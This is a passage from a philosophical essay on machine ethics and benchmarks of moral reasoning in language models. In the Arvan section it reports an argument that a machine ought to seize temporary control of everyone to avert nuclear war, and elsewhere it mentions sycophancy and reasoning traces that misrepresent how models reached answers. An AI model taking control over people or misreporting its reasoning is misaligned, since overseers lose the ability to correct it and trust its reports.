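The best-known defence of the second step is "Virtue and Reason" (1979), a paper by the philosopher John McDowell. McDowell agreed with Aristotle that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtle a moral code is, he argued, there will always be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that moral judgement depends on the details of each case and not on general principles at all. On this view, a fact that is a reason for an action in one situation may be no reason in another, or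 even a reason against it.

Pleasure is a good example, since the Andersons' program Jeremy counts nothing else. Suppose a man is wondering whether to mock a shy colleague in front of two workmates. Both workmates would very likely find it very pleasurable, and the colleague would very likely find it very displeasurable. Jeremy would score the joke as follows:

1.6 + 1.6 − 1.6 = 1.6

Saying nothing scores 0, so Jeremy recommends the joke. A utilitarian could say that five levels of pleasure are too coarse, because humiliation hurts much more than a joke amuses. That might change the total, but it misses the particularist's complaint. The workmates' enjoyment isn't a point in favour of the joke that something else outweighs. It is part of what makes the joke nasty, so it should count against:

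−1.6 − 1.6 − 1.6 = −4.8

Jeremy would then need a rule for when to reverse the sign. The rule "Pleasure in someone else's distress counts against an action" gives the wrong answer for the friend at the football match, who enjoys the misery of the other team's supporters and does nothing wrong. We could add an exception for sport, but McDowell predicts that another awkward case would turn up, however many exceptions we added.

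He may be right, but nobody has shown that the exceptions are endless. A defender of codes can also deny that the pleasure counts against the joke. Perhaps pleasure always counts in favour, and the cruelty of the joke is a separate wrong. *Should we stop killer robots* treats the claim that morality can't be codified as plausible but too uncertain to support a ban on a technology.

In a more modest version of the argument, moral principles exist, but nobody can apply them without already having some judgement. This version fits MedEthEx well, because someone has to see why a refusal based on religious belief differs from one based on false rumours before the program can apply its rule.

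### Rigid and flexible concepts

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Marcus Arvan presents the problem of applying principles as a dilemma for programmers, who can either give moral words fixed definitions or leave the machine some freedom to interpret them.

Fixed definitions lead to verdicts that hardly anyone accepts. A machine that may never say what it believes to be false would have to tell a murderer where his victims are hiding. A machine that may never use force against anyone who isn't using it could not drag a person off an unsafe bridge. Adding exceptions could prevent such verdicts, but people disagree about what the exceptions should be, and they would contain words such as "innocent" and "killing", which need definitions too.

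A machine that is free to interpret its rules can be too flexible. In the film *I, Robot*, robots may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The central computer sees how much people harm each other and concludes that it must enslave humanity for its own good. Programmers could rule out that interpretation in advance, but Arvan imagines a crisis in which taking control of everyone for a while is the only way to prevent a nuclear war that would kill the whole human race. He thinks the machine ought to act in that case, so a programmer who had ruled it out would again have made the definitions too rigid.

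The third option in Arvan's trilemma is for a machine to learn what moral words mean from how people behave. He expects such a machine to learn to steal and murder too, and to do so on a larger scale if it is cleverer than we are.

The trilemma shows how much a programmer leaves open by typing in a phrase such as "do no harm". But if it proved that machines cannot judge, it would also prove that people cannot, since people also interpret words to suit themselves. Arvan himself gives the example of a psychopath who watches an enemy drown and tells himself that he didn't kill him and only failed to help.

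Arvan objects to three common ways of programming a machine, but he thinks a fourth could handle the problem. He believes that people handle it through "mental time-travel", in which they simulate different pasts and futures and negotiate with each other over how to apply a principle. An AI with more processing power could plausibly do this more reliably than we do.

### Systems that learn from cases

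The argument from codifiability is weakest at its first step. A machine follows instructions, but those instructions need not be moral principles. *Should we stop killer robots* gives the example of machine learning, where the programmer specifies how the machine should draw conclusions from a large set of sample cases without having to state the conclusions. Samuel's checkers program already worked somewhat like this, since Samuel wrote a procedure for adjusting the weights and did not need to know which weights were best.

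McDowell denied that anyone could write down a set of moral rules that never goes wrong, but his claim does not rule out a physical process producing good moral judgements, as human brains do. Moor had made a related point against Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that intelligent behaviour depends on capacities that nobody can program. Moor replied that something that looks lawless at one level may be lawful at another. A detailed simulation of a human brain, which the blog post also mentions, would be an extreme example, because it would follow exact instructions, none of which would refer to right or wrong.

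MedEthEx only partly escapes the objection. It learned from cases, but it learned an explicit rule about three duties, so it could get a case involving a fourth duty wrong. A language model does not have to express what it has learned as a short list of rules, and the developers who prefer good judgement to strict procedures are relying on this.

A particularist might still doubt that learning would work. If any new detail can change how the other facts count, a thousand old cases don't settle the next one. But people also learn from a limited number of cases. If they can judge new cases well, the old ones must contain something a learner can pick up, and we would need a further argument to show that no machine could do so.

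Machines might still learn the wrong thing, or learn without understanding. Philosophers often call the ability they would then lack *phronesis*, a Greek word for practical wisdom. *In Honor of James Moor*, a 2025 retrospective on Moor's work, describes it as a self-correcting form of ethical judgement. A doctor who has it may follow a sound rule, see from a patient's face that she has misread the situation, and change course. In Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI*, the philosopher Glen Miller maintains that AI lacks this kind of practical judgement. He may be right about the systems he has in mind, but since the argument about codes has failed, his claim is an empirical one that tests of learned systems could support or refute.

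### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument is that even if autonomous weapons made moral decisions as good as ours, using them would still be wrong, because they could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. This argument does not depend on whether anyone can codify morality. Simpson (2024) summarises it in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, then rejects it as unsound.

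The argument draws on just war theory, which concerns when people may go to war and how they may fight, and which requires the right intention as well as the right target. Suppose a soldier joins the army because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. Even if he attacked only people the laws of war allow him to attack, we would still object to sending him. We would also object to sending a sociopath who felt nothing about killing the same people. Purves and colleagues think that an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, because moral reasons have no influence on it.

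Purves and colleagues consider two accounts of acting for a reason. On the first, a belief and a desire together cause the action. A medic who treats a wounded prisoner, for example, might want to relieve the prisoner's pain and believe morphine will do it. On the second, the agent takes some fact to count in favour of the action, as the medic might simply see the prisoner's pain as a reason to help. They think a machine has none of these attitudes, so it can't act for a moral reason on either account.

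They consider the absence of right reasons a strong objection to such weapons, but they do not conclude that armies must never use them, because much better results could outweigh it. *Should we stop killer robots* compares a soldier with good moral judgement, who selects the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the situation, with a machine that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. It is hard to see how the quality of the soldier's reasons could matter more than the extra 150 mistakes, especially to the people he attacked by mistake.

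The comparison with the two soldiers is also weaker than it looks. One reason to keep a racist out of the army is that he will probably do something terrible when nobody is watching. In the example we are meant to assume that he won't, but our unease may still come from expecting that he will. A machine that had proved reliable in a wide range of conditions would not give us that reason to worry.

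### Correct verdicts and moral credit

The right-reasons argument is an objection even to an autonomous weapon that decides as well as a person. *Should we stop killer robots* separates three kinds of mistake: missing a relevant fact, making the wrong moral judgement, and carrying out a sound decision badly. It reports that Purves and colleagues would still attribute moral mistakes to a weapon that behaved perfectly, because it lacks the right reasons. But if the weapon spared everyone it should have spared, this "mistake" made no difference to the verdict.

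A verdict can also be well supported when the machine that produced it has no motives. A doctor could check MYCIN's recommendation against the laboratory results and the rules it displayed, and this didn't require MYCIN to care about the patient. Likewise, if a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, the facts that make it so support accepting it, whether a person or a machine points them out. But the machine would not earn moral credit. We praise a nurse who respects the refusal because she cares about the patient's freedom, and it would be odd to praise MedEthEx for the same answer.

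How a machine reached its verdict still matters. Suppose a judge tosses a coin and then writes a learned opinion in favour of whichever side won. The opinion might support today's verdict well, but we could learn nothing from it about how she will decide tomorrow. Weizenbaum's remark that computers can flip coins in "much more sophisticated ways" than people is a fair warning about this problem. In *The ethics of AI*, the philosopher Martin Peterson points out that AI can produce the same decisions as people, but with a different causal history. To rely on a machine's verdicts, we need to know that they depend on the morally relevant facts and would change if those facts changed. We can investigate this without knowing whether the machine cares about anything.

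A sceptic could go further and say that moral reasoning itself requires consciousness, because a being that has never suffered can't see why suffering counts against an act. The objection would then be about more than credit. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues against this kind of requirement. Semler argues that a moral agent needs four capacities (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding) and that none of them depends on phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain.

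The argument about action is the simplest. Because Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, she brings her passport when she travels to Zurich, but holding the belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker so she can write on a whiteboard without any particular feeling of wanting. If beliefs, desires and intentions can all guide action without feelings, something without feelings could act intentionally.

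This is persuasive for markers and passports. A concept such as pain is a harder case, because most of us learned it partly by being hurt. Semler does not claim that any existing AI system has the four capacities. Semler also sets a demanding standard for having a moral concept. An agent must apply it in sophisticated ways, as people do, and be able to tell a moral rule from a mere convention. If Semler is right, a machine without consciousness could in principle deserve moral credit as well as reach correct verdicts.

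If Semler is wrong, someone still has to answer for a machine's mistakes. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that computers can never be moral agents, so nobody would be responsible for a decision that originated with one. It makes sense to resent a person who punches you but not a cat that bites you, and the essay treats computers like the cat. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* is more practical. It argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so it would be useful if they could recognise blame and respond to it properly. People would then have a reason to blame a robot even if it didn't deserve it, much as they might scold a dog to train it.

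Moor had agreed with part of the sceptics' case in 1979. The computers he was discussing could cause harm, but they could not be morally or legally responsible for it. He concluded that the people who hand over a decision have to find out how competent the computer is and explain why it should decide instead of a person. He expected economic pressure to make them neglect both duties. He did not infer from the computers' lack of responsibility that they must decide badly.

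## The view that language models already reason morally

In 1979 Moor could only imagine a computer that gave good reasons for decisions under fuzzy standards. Language models now produce such reasons whenever someone asks, and nobody has to give them utilities first. Suppose a friend has cooked you an unappealing meal to show that she cares, and you wonder whether to force yourself to eat it. Before Jeremy could help, you would have to list your options, name everyone they affect and rate each person's pleasure. A language model needs only a sentence or two describing the problem. It will probably mention your friend's effort, the value of honesty and your own discomfort, then suggest something like eating a little and thanking her. (Researchers can infer utilities from a model's choices afterwards, but nobody has entered any.)

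Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, which includes much moral argument. They then adjust it to produce the kinds of answers people prefer, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, this step has brought models' answers closer to human values, but it has also encouraged sycophancy, the tendency to please people instead of telling them the truth. A good moral answer might therefore come from reasoning or from sycophancy.

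### The case for the view

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) defend language models against critics of their moral reasoning. They recall that until recently, most people expected a moral machine to need a programmed moral theory, values learned from people's choices, or some undiscovered equivalent of a moral upbringing. But training on text and human feedback turned out to be enough for at least some moral reasoning.

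Defenders of this view also think moral reasoning runs from finding the relevant facts to reaching a verdict, in this case a recommended action. In the example of the two health programmes, the person who set up the sum had to do the early steps. A language model seems to do every step from an ordinary description, so defenders can fairly ask what else we would want from a person.

The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even the reasoning in the *New York Times*'s Ethicist column.

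In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested this more carefully. Using 12 short moral cases from earlier research, they asked six language models and members of the public to identify the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information that would help. A separate group of 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, but were not asked whether they agreed with the verdicts.

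No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and several did better. On the task of picking out relevant features, people would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one an estimated 58% of the time. That lead is modest, but the researchers had selected the best of four to six human responses to each case for the comparison.

### Cases that arrive ready-made

Kilov and colleagues thought this experiment had made the task too easy. The published cases might have been in the models' training data. The people who wrote those cases had also done some of the moral reasoning already by leaving out nearly everything irrelevant.

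The same is true of most research on the subject. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. By their assessment, researchers in only one paper gave the models raw information from which to extract the morally relevant details. Researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference answer in 52 papers, asked for a justification in only 33, and tested in just three whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

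Matching a reference answer is weak evidence of reasoning, as Kilov and colleagues explain with an example from arithmetic. Many people believe that division always makes numbers smaller, so a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat their mistake and would not be good at arithmetic. Reasonable people also disagree about ethics, and a model that departs from the majority may have the better argument.

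### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, meant to grade a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. It contains 1,000 scenarios, including the one about the unappealing meal. In 59% of them, the model advises a person. In the rest, an AI system has to decide what to do itself, as when a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

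The team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates. For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and another reviewed them, which produced 23,018 criteria in all. Each criterion has a weight between +3 (critically important) and −3 (critically detrimental). A response scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse.

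Suppose the meal had only three criteria:

- The response recognises that the friend cooked to show affection (+3).
- It considers a tactful way of eating less (+2).
- It recommends insulting her cooking (−3).

A response that meets only the first criterion would earn 3 points for that and 3 for avoiding the insult, out of a possible 8, for a score of 75%. It could do so whether it recommended eating the meal or leaving it. To check that the criteria leave the verdict open, the team had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where a perfect argument would score 1. So the criteria did not favour either side, but even careful human arguments of about 500 words fell well short of full marks.

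A language model, GPT-oss-120b, marks the responses. The team compared its marks with those of human experts using F1, a measure that penalises both missed criteria and undeserved credit. The model scored at least 76 out of 100 for every type of response they checked. This is good enough to compare averages over hundreds of scenarios, but the model often marks individual criteria wrongly.

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models on half the scenarios. They mainly graded the thinking trace, which is the text a model writes before its final answer. (For some commercial models, only a summary of this text was available.)

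| What the criteria ask for | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| A clear, well-supported process | 53.6% |
| A logical process that integrates the considerations | 47.9% |
| Help in choosing what to do | 50.1% |
| No harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |

These are the averages of the paper's figures for each model. (Its text gives lower ones for logic and harmlessness, 41.5% and 77.5%.)

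The models did worst at relating conflicting considerations to each other, which is the part closest to weighing them. In a scenario about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the possibility that students who relied on the tutors would think less for themselves and play worse in their next tournament, a connection that GPT-5-mini made.

The low scores for helpfulness are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied only 32.3% of those criteria, and in one trace it merely noted that it should provide "a balanced analysis". But a trace is partly a plan, and a model can leave its practical suggestions for the final answer, so a low score for the trace does not necessarily mean that the advice was poor.

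### A leaning towards certain theories

In a second test, the team asked models to reason within a named moral theory in 150 further examples, 30 for each of five theories. On average, models satisfied 65.9% of the criteria for Kantian deontology, which requires people to act only on principles that everyone could act on, and 64.8% for act utilitarianism. The average was 58.0% for Aristotelian virtue ethics, which is based on what a person of good character would do, and 56.7% for Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from the rules that self-interested people would agree to in a bargain. For Scanlon's contractualism, which is based on principles nobody could reasonably reject, scores ranged from 41.3% to 72%.

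The models were following instructions, so their scores measure how well they can apply a theory, not which theory they favour. A student who has read more Kant than Gauthier will probably write a better Kantian essay without being a Kantian. Chiu and colleagues describe the result as partiality towards particular theories, but they also suggest that the academic literature covers some theories more than others, which fits a difference in ability.

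The difference still matters to users, because a model may imitate virtue ethics less well than utilitarianism. Someone who asks it for advice based on virtue ethics may not know the theory well enough to notice.

### Model size, mathematics and coding

Larger language models usually do better on tests than smaller ones from the same family, but on MoReBench the smallest model did best in three of the five families compared, and the middle one did best in the other two. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models can take some steps without writing them down, and a marker can give credit only for the steps that are written down.

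They therefore also calculated a length-corrected score, multiplying the original by 1,000 and dividing by the average number of characters in a response. The largest model then came first in four of the five families. This correction is severe, because a response that scores 60 in 2,000 characters drops to 30. Since the original score favors longer responses and the corrected one strongly favors shorter ones, whether larger models appear to do better depends on which score is used.

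The team also compared the scores with results on tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and user preference. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro, known for its results in mathematics and coding competitions, satisfied only 26.9% of the criteria for logical process, the lowest figure of all.

This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that moral reasoning is just general reasoning applied to moral questions. With only 14 models, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. All 14 were also fairly capable, so we can't use the comparison to determine whether moral reasoning requires some minimum of general ability.

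### When models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar think MoReBench makes the models look worse than they are. The philosophers had to list everything a good analysis might mention, while the models wrote their analyses without knowing what was on the list. A good adviser leaves out minor points, so omitting one doesn't show that she failed to think of it.

To make the comparison fairer, Zhu and Lazar gave three frontier models and four small ones the philosophers' task of writing criteria for 100 scenarios. They then used the benchmark's marker to check how much of the human list each model's list captured.

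| Model | Score for its open-ended answers | Criteria captured by its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2% |

The models can plainly identify most of what the philosophers thought relevant. The four small models came out before the benchmark, so they can't have memorised its criteria.

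But their success also limits what we can learn from the result. Frontier models average only about 3 points more than small ones on the list-writing task, compared with about 15 points more on open-ended answers. Apparently, a small model can list what matters in a case nearly as well as a large one but writes a much weaker analysis of it. The list-writing task seems to test knowledge of the relevant considerations more than the ability to weigh them. Zhu and Lazar partly accept this. They say that writing criteria tests a model's knowledge, while an open-ended answer tests whether the model can organise that knowledge.

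Size may not explain the gap in open-ended answers. On the full set of 500 scenarios, a newer small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, scored 72.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 70.2. Zhu and Lazar suspect that later stages of training teach a model how to select and arrange information it already has.

### Considerations that only one side found

Across 100 scenarios and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar found 5,748 considerations that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the human list, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. To be counted, a consideration had to pass two checks, a mathematical comparison of wording and a separate reading of both lists by GPT-5.4. The researchers had selected scenarios where the human lists seemed likely to have the most unique content, so the ratio might be higher for the whole set.

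The models' apparent advantage in this figure depends heavily on what we count as a moral consideration. The largest group of model-only items (2,559) concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the reasons to the conclusion. Another 829 concerned uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective. This is advice about how to think through any dilemma, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of it may not count as a substantive moral consideration.

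If we count only items about consequences, duties, rights, autonomy and the obligations of a role, the models listed 1,448 and the philosophers 1,330, so the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1. Among the items that only one side mentioned, the philosophers found slightly more consequences and the models found more duties and rights. The result is still impressive, because it puts the models about level with trained philosophers.

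### Revising the human criteria

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human criteria were badly written. The benchmark's instructions asked for criteria that most good responses would meet, each covering one point. But a philosopher might ask whether a solution was "suitable and humane", or require a response both to mention a consideration and to explain how it affected the conclusion. When a human criterion and a model's criterion made much the same point, models' responses met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%.

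GPT-5.4 then checked all 11,450 human criteria for the public scenarios and rewrote those it classified as too narrow, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. The two models revised 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and each model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

Some of this gain is probably deserved, because a criterion that requires one particular argument is unfair to responses with equally good alternatives. But a more general criterion is also easier to meet. Suppose a philosopher's original criterion is that the response explains why the friend's affection matters more than your discomfort, and the revised one is only that it considers the friend's feelings. A response could meet the revised criterion by mentioning those feelings and then ignoring them, whereas the original requires weighing them against your discomfort.

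The revised scores give some reason to worry about this. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the revised test barely separates them. Both may reason well about these cases, or the test may have become too easy to detect the difference. We would need to mark human answers against the same revised criteria to know how good a score of 89 is.

Language models also did nearly all the work in this reanalysis. They wrote the rival criteria, revised the human-written ones, reviewed the revisions and marked the answers. Both models that revised the criteria were among those whose scores rose. There is no evidence of cheating, but models may share habits of phrasing and a tendency toward general, balanced statements, and a human panel might have revised the criteria differently. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that criteria of this kind cannot test whether a recommendation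 is logically coherent with the argument for it.

### Mature language

A sceptic might say that all these tests reward models for using the vocabulary of moral reasoning. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that models have the vocabulary without the reasoning, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People think about punishment and self-interest at the first two stages, social expectations and rules at the middle two, and abstract principles at the last two.

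The team gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including Heinz's choice whether to steal a drug. They asked for a direct answer, then for step-by-step reasoning, and then for an answer in the role of a moral philosopher. Other language models assigned a stage to each of the more than 600 responses.

| Stage | Models' responses | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
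| 5–6 | 86% | about 20% |

Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Model size made a small but statistically significant difference, and how the team posed the question made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has given the models the rhetoric of mature moral thought without the development that normally leads to it.

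The high stages support little of this conclusion. A model trained on the works of adults need not repeat a child's development, and we would not doubt a philosopher's reasoning just because she always appealed to principles. Kasat and colleagues also argue that a system which gives identical outputs for different problems is not reasoning about them. But the identical outputs were stage labels. A model could appeal to the right to life in one dilemma and the importance of truth in another, reach opposite kinds of verdict, and be scored at stage 6 both times. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular, since the highest stages resemble what developers train models to write.

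Their finding about actions would be more damaging. Most models' stated reasons broadly agreed with their chosen actions, but some models defended their answers in the language of stages 5 and 6 and chose actions that better fitted stages 3 and 4. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for large models trained specifically for reasoning.

A model's answer is inconsistent if it ranks life above property but recommends that Heinz leave the drug because stealing is illegal. Kohlberg's stages may not reveal this inconsistency, because they classify reasons, and people at any stage can defend stealing the drug or leaving it. A better test would check whether the reasons a model gives support the action it recommends. Kasat and colleagues propose a similar test that uses pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer conflicts with the correct one.

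Kasat and colleagues cite older evidence that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote reasoning traces that did not reflect the process behind their answers. This is a problem for any benchmark that grades traces, including MoReBench.

### Switching between theories

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason in four steps and used another model to divide 100 points among the same five moral theories at each step. The theory with the most points changed in 55% to 58% of the moves from one step to the next, and fewer than a fifth of the chains of reasoning kept the same leading theory throughout.

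These switches between theories may be reasonable, even if they could look opportunistic. The leading theory typically averaged only 24 to 29 points, when an even split would give each theory 20, so a small change in emphasis can count as a switch. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the switches they examined as logically justified. When Huang and colleagues made models stick to one theory, the models' agreement with the reference answers fell from 60.8% to 53.4%. People also consider both an act's consequences and whether it breaks a promise, and few of us would call that incoherent.

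More worryingly, when someone argued against a model's conclusion, the model was 1.29 times as likely to abandon it if its reasoning had switched often between moral theories. Because a reasoner should sometimes change its mind, this would be a defect only if bad arguments worked as well as good ones.

### Details that should not matter

Kilov and colleagues designed a second experiment to test whether models could find the relevant facts for themselves. They took 12 unpublished stories about everyday life, removed morally loaded words that might reveal the answer, and left the relevant features among irrelevant ones. They added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people compared the results.

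This time three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at picking out what mattered: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. The estimates imply that people would have preferred Claude's answer to the public's about 41 times in 100. The other three did about as well as the public. Once they had a set of features, all six were comparable to people at explaining why the features mattered and at reaching a conclusion. (The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the tasks, which is awkward for anyone who uses philosophers' answers as the standard.)

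This experiment is a more realistic test than the first because its stories, like most real dilemmas, came without a list of what mattered. But it covered only 12 stories about personal relationships and used models from 2024 and early 2025. It gives good reason to think that tidy cases can fail to reveal a weakness, but weaker evidence that current models still have that weakness. Lazar co-wrote both this paper and the more optimistic reanalysis of MoReBench. The two are consistent, because a model may have learned everything that could matter in a dilemma and still fail to identify it in a messy story.

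Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues found incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Zhu and Lazar also cite Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who found that models' moral decisions showed amplified human biases.

Emotion is sometimes relevant to a moral judgment. If a patient refuses treatment because he is terrified, his fear affects whether the refusal is autonomous. But if the person describing the case is sad about something else, her sadness is no reason to override him. A model that changes its verdict because of her sadness has made a mistake, however good its explanation sounds. People make this mistake too, so it doesn't prove that a model doesn't reason at all, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single answer.

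### Performance and competence

Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguished moral performance from moral competence in *Nature* in February 2026. As May explained to UAB Reporter, a system performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them based on morally relevant considerations. Most evidence for the view that models reason morally, including people's preference for the models' advice, is evidence of performance.

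Scale AI, where several of the benchmark's creators worked, has been less cautious. In a post also called *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) wrote that language models "do not fundamentally understand the values projected onto them." The benchmark can't support this claim, because a model's failure to mention something doesn't show that it lacks understanding, and a high score wouldn't show understanding either.

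May and his co-authors describe tests that would provide better evidence. They say researchers should write questions that are absent from the models' training data and would mislead a system that is only guessing at the expected answer. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Researchers should also repeat each question in different words and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice. Most importantly, researchers should vary both relevant and irrelevant details.

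We can build a small test of this kind from the case of the patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it.

| Change to the case | Should it affect the reasoning? |
|---|---|
| He refuses because of a false rumour about the drug | Yes, because his refusal is no longer fully autonomous |
| He would probably recover without the drug | Yes, because much less is at stake |
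| He refuses on a Tuesday, not a Monday | No |
| The nurse describing the case has just had bad news from home | No |
| The question offers two options instead of asking for advice | No |

A model that always recommends accepting the refusal would handle the last three rows correctly and fail the first. A model that reacts to every detail would do the opposite. The second row shows why researchers also have to look at the model's reasons. The health-care worker should accept the refusal whether or not the patient would recover, but a competent adviser would see that the decision is much easier if the patient would recover.

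Anyone who thinks language models already reason morally should welcome a test like this, since a model that passed across thousands of new cases would be doing most of what we mean by moral reasoning. May doesn't think any current system has moral competence, though he allows that a future one might. The evidence so far seems to me to leave the question more open than May does, because a model can fail on some cases and still be competent on many others.

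Somebody still has to decide which details belong in which half of the table. Everyone agrees about Tuesday, and nearly everyone agrees about the false rumour. But suppose the person you could save is your mother instead of a stranger. An act utilitarian holds that this makes no difference in itself, while most people think it matters a great deal. May and his co-authors discuss a related difficulty that they call the problem of pluralism, which is that moral norms vary between cultures. They suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop tests for different cultures. Those tests could show whether a model responds to the considerations that a particular group regards as relevant, but not whether the group is right about them.

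## What calculation adds once utilities are fixed

Once somebody has chosen the theory and supplied the utilities, a computer helps little with a moral calculation as short as Jeremy's six multiplications. It helps more with calculations that have billions of options, and it can also perform operations other than addition on utilities and principles.

### Finding the best combination

Many people with kidney failure have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but has the wrong blood or tissue type. Kidney exchange lets two such pairs swap donors. Each donor has to be compatible with the other pair's patient, a condition Roth, Sönmez and Ünver call a "double coincidence of wants" in *Efficient Kidney Exchange*. By 2017, about 10% of living-donor kidney transplants in the United States came through exchanges, according to *Operation Frames and Clubs in Kidney Exchange* (2017).

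Suppose four pairs have joined a kidney exchange and three swaps are possible: pair 1 with pair 2, worth 7 units; pair 2 with pair 3, worth 10; and pair 3 with pair 4, worth 7. Each donor has only one kidney to give, so each pair can take part in only one swap. A coordinator who takes the highest-valued swap first matches pairs 2 and 3. Pairs 1 and 4 can't swap with each other, so their patients get no kidney and the total is 10. Matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 produces 14, and all four patients get a kidney.

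If the two patients in a swap share its value equally, patients 2 and 3 each lose 1.5 units under the better plan, while patients 1 and 4 each gain 3.5 units. Under a rule that adds up utilities, the plan is worth choosing because the total rises by 4 units.

With three possible kidney swaps, a person can check every combination by hand. But each swap either happens or doesn't, so every extra one doubles the number of combinations, and 30 possible swaps give more than a billion. In *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets*, Abraham, Blum and Sandholm simulated markets based on American patient data. Markets with 5,000 patients had about 360 million possible two-way and three-way swaps on average.

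Real programmes write the problem as an integer program, which consists of yes-or-no choices, a total to maximise and some constraints. For the four pairs it looks like this:

maximise 7a + 10b + 7c, where a + b ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1

The variables a, b and c stand for the three swaps in order, and each is 1 if the swap goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The first constraint stops pair 2 from joining two swaps, and the second does the same for pair 3. The program in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) has the same form, with one variable for each permitted exchange and a weight that somebody has to supply.

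A solver does not have to list every combination. If b is 1, then a and c must be 0 and the total is 10. If b is 0, the total can reach 14. Once the solver has found the plan worth 14, it can discard every combination that includes b without checking each one. In larger problems, it calculates upper limits on the total by temporarily allowing fractions of a swap, which makes the arithmetic much easier. When it finishes, it has proved that no other combination does better.

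Even writing out the whole program can take more memory than a computer has, so Abraham and colleagues started with a small part of it and added the rest only where needed. A standard commercial solver ran out of memory on all ten of their simulated markets with 1,000 patients, while their method found exact solutions for markets with more than 10,000. The Alliance for Paired Donation, an American exchange, adopted the method and ran it every two weeks. The team wanted exact solutions because patients could die if a solution fell short of the best one. Some cases still take too long to solve exactly. Even the faster algorithm in Tian and Xiao's *A Faster Deterministic Algorithm for Kidney Exchange via Representative Set* (2026) takes time that grows exponentially with the number of transplants.

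Critics complain that Jeremy compares only the actions its user has typed in, and search partly solves this problem. A kidney exchange program starts with possible swaps and builds the plans itself, so it can recommend one involving hundreds of people that no coordinator had thought of. But it only combines the kinds of exchange that people have described to it. People began with two-way swaps, then added three-way swaps and later chains, which start with a donor who wants nothing in return. A solver set up for two-way swaps would never have suggested chains. *Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation* estimates that chains whose operations need not happen simultaneously increased the number of exchange transplants by more than 10%.

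### Where a ranking flips

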